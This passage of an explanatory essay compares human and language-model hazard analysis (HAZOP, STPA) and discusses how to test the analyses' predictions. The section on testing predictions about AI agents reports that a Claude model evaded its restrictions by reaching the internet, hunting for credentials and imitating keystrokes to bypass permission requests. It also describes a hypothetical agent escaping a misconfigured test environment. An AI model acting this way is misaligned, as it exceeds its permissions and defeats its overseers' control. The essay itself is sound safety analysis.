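A fair comparison would assign analysts to the methods at random and give them equal time. Someone with no stake in either method would choose several accidents of different kinds and keep them secret. Judges would then compare the analysts' scenarios with the accidents without knowing who used which method.

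### Language models as analysts

Hazard analysis takes time, and a language model can draft a list of hazards in minutes, but a plausible draft can still be wrong. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2025) tested four models. All of them scored above 86 per cent for similarity to a reference analysis, but only 19 to 37 per cent of the scenarios they wrote were valid in meaning. One model produced an average of 34 scenarios per worksheet. At those rates, between six and 13 would be valid, and someone would have to identify them. The safeguards the models proposed were mostly procedures, such as instructions to staff, with few changes to the design.

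*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) summarises other tests. In a 2023 test, 64 per cent of a model's answers contained something useful. In a 2024 test, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 wrote for an STPA. Current models are probably better, but these tests don't form a trend because they used different systems and judges.

In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out STPA and FRAM without an expert's help. Both models' analyses had weaknesses, but ChatGPT's analyses were generally more comprehensive and followed the instructions more closely.

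Better instructions might improve a model's hazard analysis. In *AI-assisted HAZOP*, a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) used a sequence of prompts and a few worked examples to guide a model through the analysis of a portable water production system. Experts on the system then reviewed the output for coverage, accuracy and usefulness. Fulford and colleagues see the model as an aid in the early stages of finding hazards, and they still advise caution. Expert review can catch impossible scenarios but can't show that the plausible ones will happen.

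### When the draft comes first

Siddique worries less about the model's errors than about what its draft stops people from considering, an effect he calls the competence shadow. An engineer who starts from a model's list tends to look for more hazards of the same kind. She spends most of her time checking the list and doubts herself when she thinks of something that isn't on it. Her manager may also give her less time because the draft was produced so quickly.

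Siddique turns this into a calculation. Suppose an engineer working alone finds 85 per cent of the hazards, and the model finds 65 per cent. With the model's draft in front of her, she considers only 80 per cent of the possible problems, has 30 per cent of her effort left for looking beyond the draft, keeps 70 per cent of the findings that the draft lacks, and has 60 per cent of the usual time. Her chance of finding a hazard that the model missed falls to

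0.85 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.086.

Together they find 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.086 = 0.68, or 68 per cent, which is less than she would have found alone. The paper compares this with other ways of working:

| Way of working | People | Hazards found (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer alone | 1 | 85 |
| Model drafts, engineer reviews | 1 | 68 |
| Engineers and model work separately, then combine their lists | 3 | 88 |
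| Engineer writes her list first, then the model adds to it | 1 | 90 |

Siddique says that the values behind these percentages are illustrative and that nobody has measured them in safety engineering. The comparison is also uneven, because the separate analysis has three engineers and the review has one. With one engineer, his formula gives 84 per cent for the separate analysis, slightly less than for the engineer alone. With three reviewers, the figure for reviewing the model's draft is 73 per cent. Separate analysis still scores higher, but by much less than in the table.

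The formula also assumes that an engineer with 30 per cent of her effort left finds 30 per cent as much as she would with all of it. But the first hour of a search may turn up more than the fifth, and the formula would then overstate the damage.

Other work provides some evidence for the general idea. Siddique cites a field experiment with 758 consultants, in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. But consultants solving business problems may behave differently from engineers looking for hazards. To test the theory directly, researchers would have to give engineers the same system under each way of working and count the hazards they find.

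The clinic doesn't need to wait for that experiment. Its receptionists can spend perhaps an hour writing down their own worries before anyone shows them a model's list. Carlucci and colleagues started from about 250 drafts written by a model, and they acknowledge that starting this way can skew which scenarios people consider.

### A tool that analyses itself

A language model that helps with hazard analysis can itself cause harm, for example by citing a safety standard that doesn't exist. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) built such a tool and applied STPA to it. In their tool, ordinary software creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe command. The model has to fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply, so it can't skip one unnoticed.

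The analysis of the tool identified hazards such as emailing a report with known errors and using a doctored system description that steers the results. Tetteh and colleagues turned these hazards into eight principles for running the tool, including recording every request to the model and blocking faulty reports from being sent. Another 21 principles govern what the tool writes.

They then checked whether the tool would reach the same principles when it analysed its own design. With two Claude models, it recovered all eight principles in the first group and 18 of the other 21. With a weaker pair of models, it recovered three of the eight and 12 of the 21. The eight also emerged from an analysis of a second tool, which other people had written.

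These results are mainly evidence of consistency. Tetteh and colleagues had derived the eight principles with STPA, so recovering them with STPA does not show that they are the right ones. The tool also had a rulebook that contained them, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the tool raised the most hazards of this kind when it had no rulebook. A program counted a principle as recovered if the text contained matching words. This method is easy to repeat, but it doesn't distinguish a sound argument from a passing mention.

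The principles for writing raised the tool's average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85 on a small held-out set of adversarial prompts, whereas a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest did not raise it. Tetteh and colleagues also report that the tool suddenly covered every principle in an early trial, but that this did not happen again once they removed the randomness from the model's answers. A result from a single run of a language model may therefore be due to chance.

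Software found it as difficult to compare lists as the researchers in London had. When two models analysed the same system, the first version of the program compared only their labels and reported total disagreement, because the models had used different names for the same controller. A later version compared the words and another compared the meaning, which raised agreement by 43 to 61 percentage points for most kinds of entry. An analyst who reads that two teams or two models "agree on 40 per cent of hazards" should therefore ask what counted as the same hazard.

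None of the paper's main findings concerns whether the hazards that the tool lists later occur.

### Testing predictions about AI agents

Incidents at AI companies can test Carlucci and colleagues' predictions about coding agents only if the incidents happened after the analysis. Before the analysis, Anthropic had documented cases in which its model Claude Mythos Preview got around its restrictions. The model found ways to reach the internet, searched for login credentials, and imitated keystrokes to get past permission requests. OpenAI had also reported about 1,000 moderately severe alerts from five months of monitoring its coding agents. Carlucci and colleagues used both accounts to build their model company, so their statement that an agent may work around a restriction does not count as a successful prediction.

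For later incidents, an assessor has to separate the causes that the analysis names from those outside its boundary. Take an evaluation in which an agent is supposed to attack practice computers, but the operators have set it up wrongly and the agent can reach another company's real ones:

| Feature of such an incident | Place in the analysis |
|---|---|
| The agent has more permissions than its task requires | One of the eight hazards |
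| Overseers react only after the damage | One of the eight hazards |
| Safeguards do not match the agent's abilities | One of the eight hazards |
| Somebody configured the test environment wrongly | Appears in the description of the company, but none of the seven commands covers it |
| The damage is to another company | Outside the boundary |

The last two rows matter most for preventing a repeat. Carlucci and colleagues mention that a badly configured test environment might let an agent escape, but their control structure includes nobody who builds or checks such environments. They also define losses from the developer's point of view, so harm to an outsider counts only through its effects on the developer, such as legal trouble or damage to its reputation. They drew the boundary there deliberately, because a wider one would have made the analysis too vague to act on. But the warfarin service's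 worst problems also occurred at a boundary, where patients passed from one organisation to another.

### Predictions too general to fail

The three hazards in the table would fit almost any serious incident, even though they look like successful predictions. "Overseers react too late" is true of nearly every case in which damage occurs, because damage that they prevent in time rarely becomes an incident. The list is also long enough that someone who reads about an accident and then looks through the 250 scenarios will probably find one that resembles it, and in hindsight the resemblance will seem obvious.

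An assessor can use decoys to check whether the hazards are vague enough to match unrelated incidents. She gives judges the list of hazards and accounts of several incidents, some from quite different systems, without telling them which system the list is about. Suppose the judges match five of the eight hazards to the coding agent's incident, but also match four to a mix-up in a hospital pharmacy. Most of the apparent success then comes from the hazards being vague.

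A prediction is more informative if it could turn out false. OpenAI's forecasts from replayed conversations gave a rate for each kind of misbehaviour, so readers could see that one of them was wrong by a factor of 21. The clinic can make its scenarios similarly specific. Instead of "Nobody will notice the hot dressing in time", it can write "In the first three months, when patients ask to move a wound check and mention a symptom late in the request, the assistant will fail to alert the nurse in 10 to 21 per cent of cases". If the nurse finds that it missed 40 per cent, the test or the patients differed in some way from what the analyst assumed.

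The clinic also has to look for problems that nobody predicted. Before release, the manager seals the list of scenarios in an envelope. For three months, a doctor who hasn't read the list collects everything that goes wrong. Staff will report only some of the problems, so she also checks patients' complaints, letters from the hospital and a weekly sample of administrative messages. She describes each problem before anyone opens the envelope. Suppose she finds 12 problems, of which nine are on the list and the other three all involve the laboratory. The analyst then needs to add the laboratory to her map, rather than add more of the assistant's mistakes to the list.
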